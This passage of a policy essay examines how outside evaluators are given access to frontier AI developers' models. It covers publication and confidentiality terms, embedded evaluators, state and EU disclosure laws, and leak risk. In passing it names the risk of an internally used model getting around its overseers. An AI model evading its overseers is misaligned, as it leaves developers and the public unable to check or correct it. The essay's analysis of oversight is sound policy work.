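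The limit on conversations may matter more than it seems, because evaluators can request only records they know about. An employee can tell them that an important test exists or that a chart leaves something out. In October OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators may learn little from staff even when OpenAI permits a conversation.

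### What evaluators may publish

Contracts from before the pledges show how much control a developer can have. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes its agreements with outside testers. One requires testers to get written approval before they publish anything. The company's confidential information includes the outputs of any unreleased model and whatever testers produce by using it.

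Another extract lets testers publish research results from the publicly released version of an OpenAI model. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and doesn't cover information developed independently by people without access to OpenAI's secrets. Trade secret law has a similar exception, which lets a competitor rediscover a manufacturing process. The exception for independent development is of little use for findings about an unreleased model, because nobody outside the company has another copy to test. These terms therefore restrict testers most when the public has no other way to learn the result.

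Control over publication was still in dispute after the September pledges. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of a report.

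The November agreements give evaluators more freedom than the 2025 extracts do. Transluce controls its own report, although OpenAI can read it in advance and request redactions. Transluce will list the access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

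As an extra restriction, Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not what the employee had said.

The most serious restriction concerns models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will study at least one but is not allowed to publish any results about it. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, a part of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees the company's safety work. The committee could act on a warning, but other researchers could not judge whether Transluce was right or whether the committee had responded sensibly.

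A time limit would address part of this problem. In software security, people who find a flaw often report it privately to the maker and publish it once the maker has had time to fix it. If evaluators could publish results about an internal model after six months, OpenAI could use that time to improve its safeguards but could not keep the results secret indefinitely. OpenAI's November protocols include "responsible disclosure periods", but Transluce's description of its terms gives no end date for the restriction on internal models.

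### What the law requires

A company can't opt out of a law the way it can decline to renew a voluntary agreement. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the risk of a model used internally getting around its overseers. According to Charnock and colleagues, these developers must also give the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of risks from internal use. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

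New York's RAISE Act requires developers to have a framework that covers internal use and to provide confidential quarterly summaries of the risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a report on each model describing how its developer uses it, including to develop or test other models. Developers must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity.

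These rules mostly send detailed information to officials and a general account to the public. California lets developers redact trade secrets and security details. This is reasonable for the design of a safeguard, but a company can argue that almost any measurement of an unreleased model is commercially valuable. Charnock and colleagues note that neither the Californian law nor the European code specifies what developers must disclose about their internal models, so one company could comply by reporting test scores and another by only describing its procedures.

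SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check its claims. A group of academics had recommended more at the request of California's governor. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called for a policy of "trust but verify", with protection for whistleblowers and "safe harbors" for outside evaluators. Safe harbors would protect researchers from legal action if they followed certain rules, so they could test a released model without first needing the developer's goodwill. Bommasani and colleagues noted that Illinois and New York were then considering bills that included annual third-party audits.

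### A proposal for internal models

For the disclosures they recommend about internal models, Charnock and colleagues propose a public summary, with more detailed information for regulators and trusted reviewers. Developers would update it every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. The proposal gives priority to four questions:

- what worrying behaviour the developer watches for, and what it would do about it
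- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

Answering the second question comes closest to disclosing a capability finding. A developer could say that an internal model is far better at hacking than any model on sale, without giving a score or describing the method. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first about some sensitive facts, such as whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, and publishing them after a short delay.

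They recognise that disclosure could have perverse effects. A company might avoid examining its practices closely so that it has nothing embarrassing to report, or point to a competitor with weaker rules to excuse its own. They also accept that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the models.

Even so, Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead people, because a written claim can count against the developer if it later proves false. This risk deters a company only if someone can eventually find out the truth. Reuters describes Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking trillion-dollar valuations, which gives them a strong reason to present their models favourably in the meantime. The proposal also lets developers decide, for now, which details are safe to publish, so a company could follow it and still publish a very vague summary.

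### Who gets in, and how many

An evaluator's independence is harder to judge when it also does business with the company. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, working through Faculty, its AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture had announced a joint business group in December 2025 and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

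Transluce has removed one source of pressure by refusing payment. But OpenAI must still approve each member of Transluce's team and will decide what access to offer in 2027, so Transluce still has the reason Lawrence Chan described to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Encouragingly, Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months after METR's critical review, though a single case can't show that every developer would do the same. Companies would have less opportunity to reward friendly evaluators if a regulator assigned the evaluators.

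Developers also worry about leaks. Quist assumes that the risk rises in proportion to the number of people who know a secret. If so, telling six evaluators about a finding that 2,000 employees already knew would raise the risk by only 0.3 per cent, but telling them about one that only 40 employees knew would raise it by 15 per cent. Kokotajlo's proposal to let in 10,000 researchers would make the risk six times as large for the finding known to 2,000 employees. The risk of leaks is therefore a poor reason to exclude a few evaluators from widely known findings, but a better one for keeping thousands of people away from closely held training methods.

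Evaluators might be riskier than the average employee if they go on to work with a competitor. One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having the developer's staff watch evaluators at work and banning anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both could reduce leaks, but employees may be less frank with evaluators if a colleague is watching. The ban would also make comparisons like METR's four-company report harder, unless an organisation had enough staff for separate teams.

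A few people with full access may still notice less than many people with partial access. Suppose a developer's safety argument contains a mistake. If six evaluators work independently and each have a 10 per cent chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. If 100 outside experts each have only a 2 per cent chance, because they can read only the public version, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. These figures are invented. Six colleagues who use the same methods will probably do worse than six independent people. If the mistake lies entirely in evidence that the developer has removed, the 100 experts have no chance of finding it.

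The CDC settled the botulinum case using the strain itself, but Eric Johnson had come close using only the published experiments. If California had shared the strain with the CDC on condition that nobody published anything, Johnson would have had no data to question the discovery. Transluce's agreement puts other researchers in that position with OpenAI's internal models, and Transluce itself writes that embedded assessments cannot replace public transparency and oversight.
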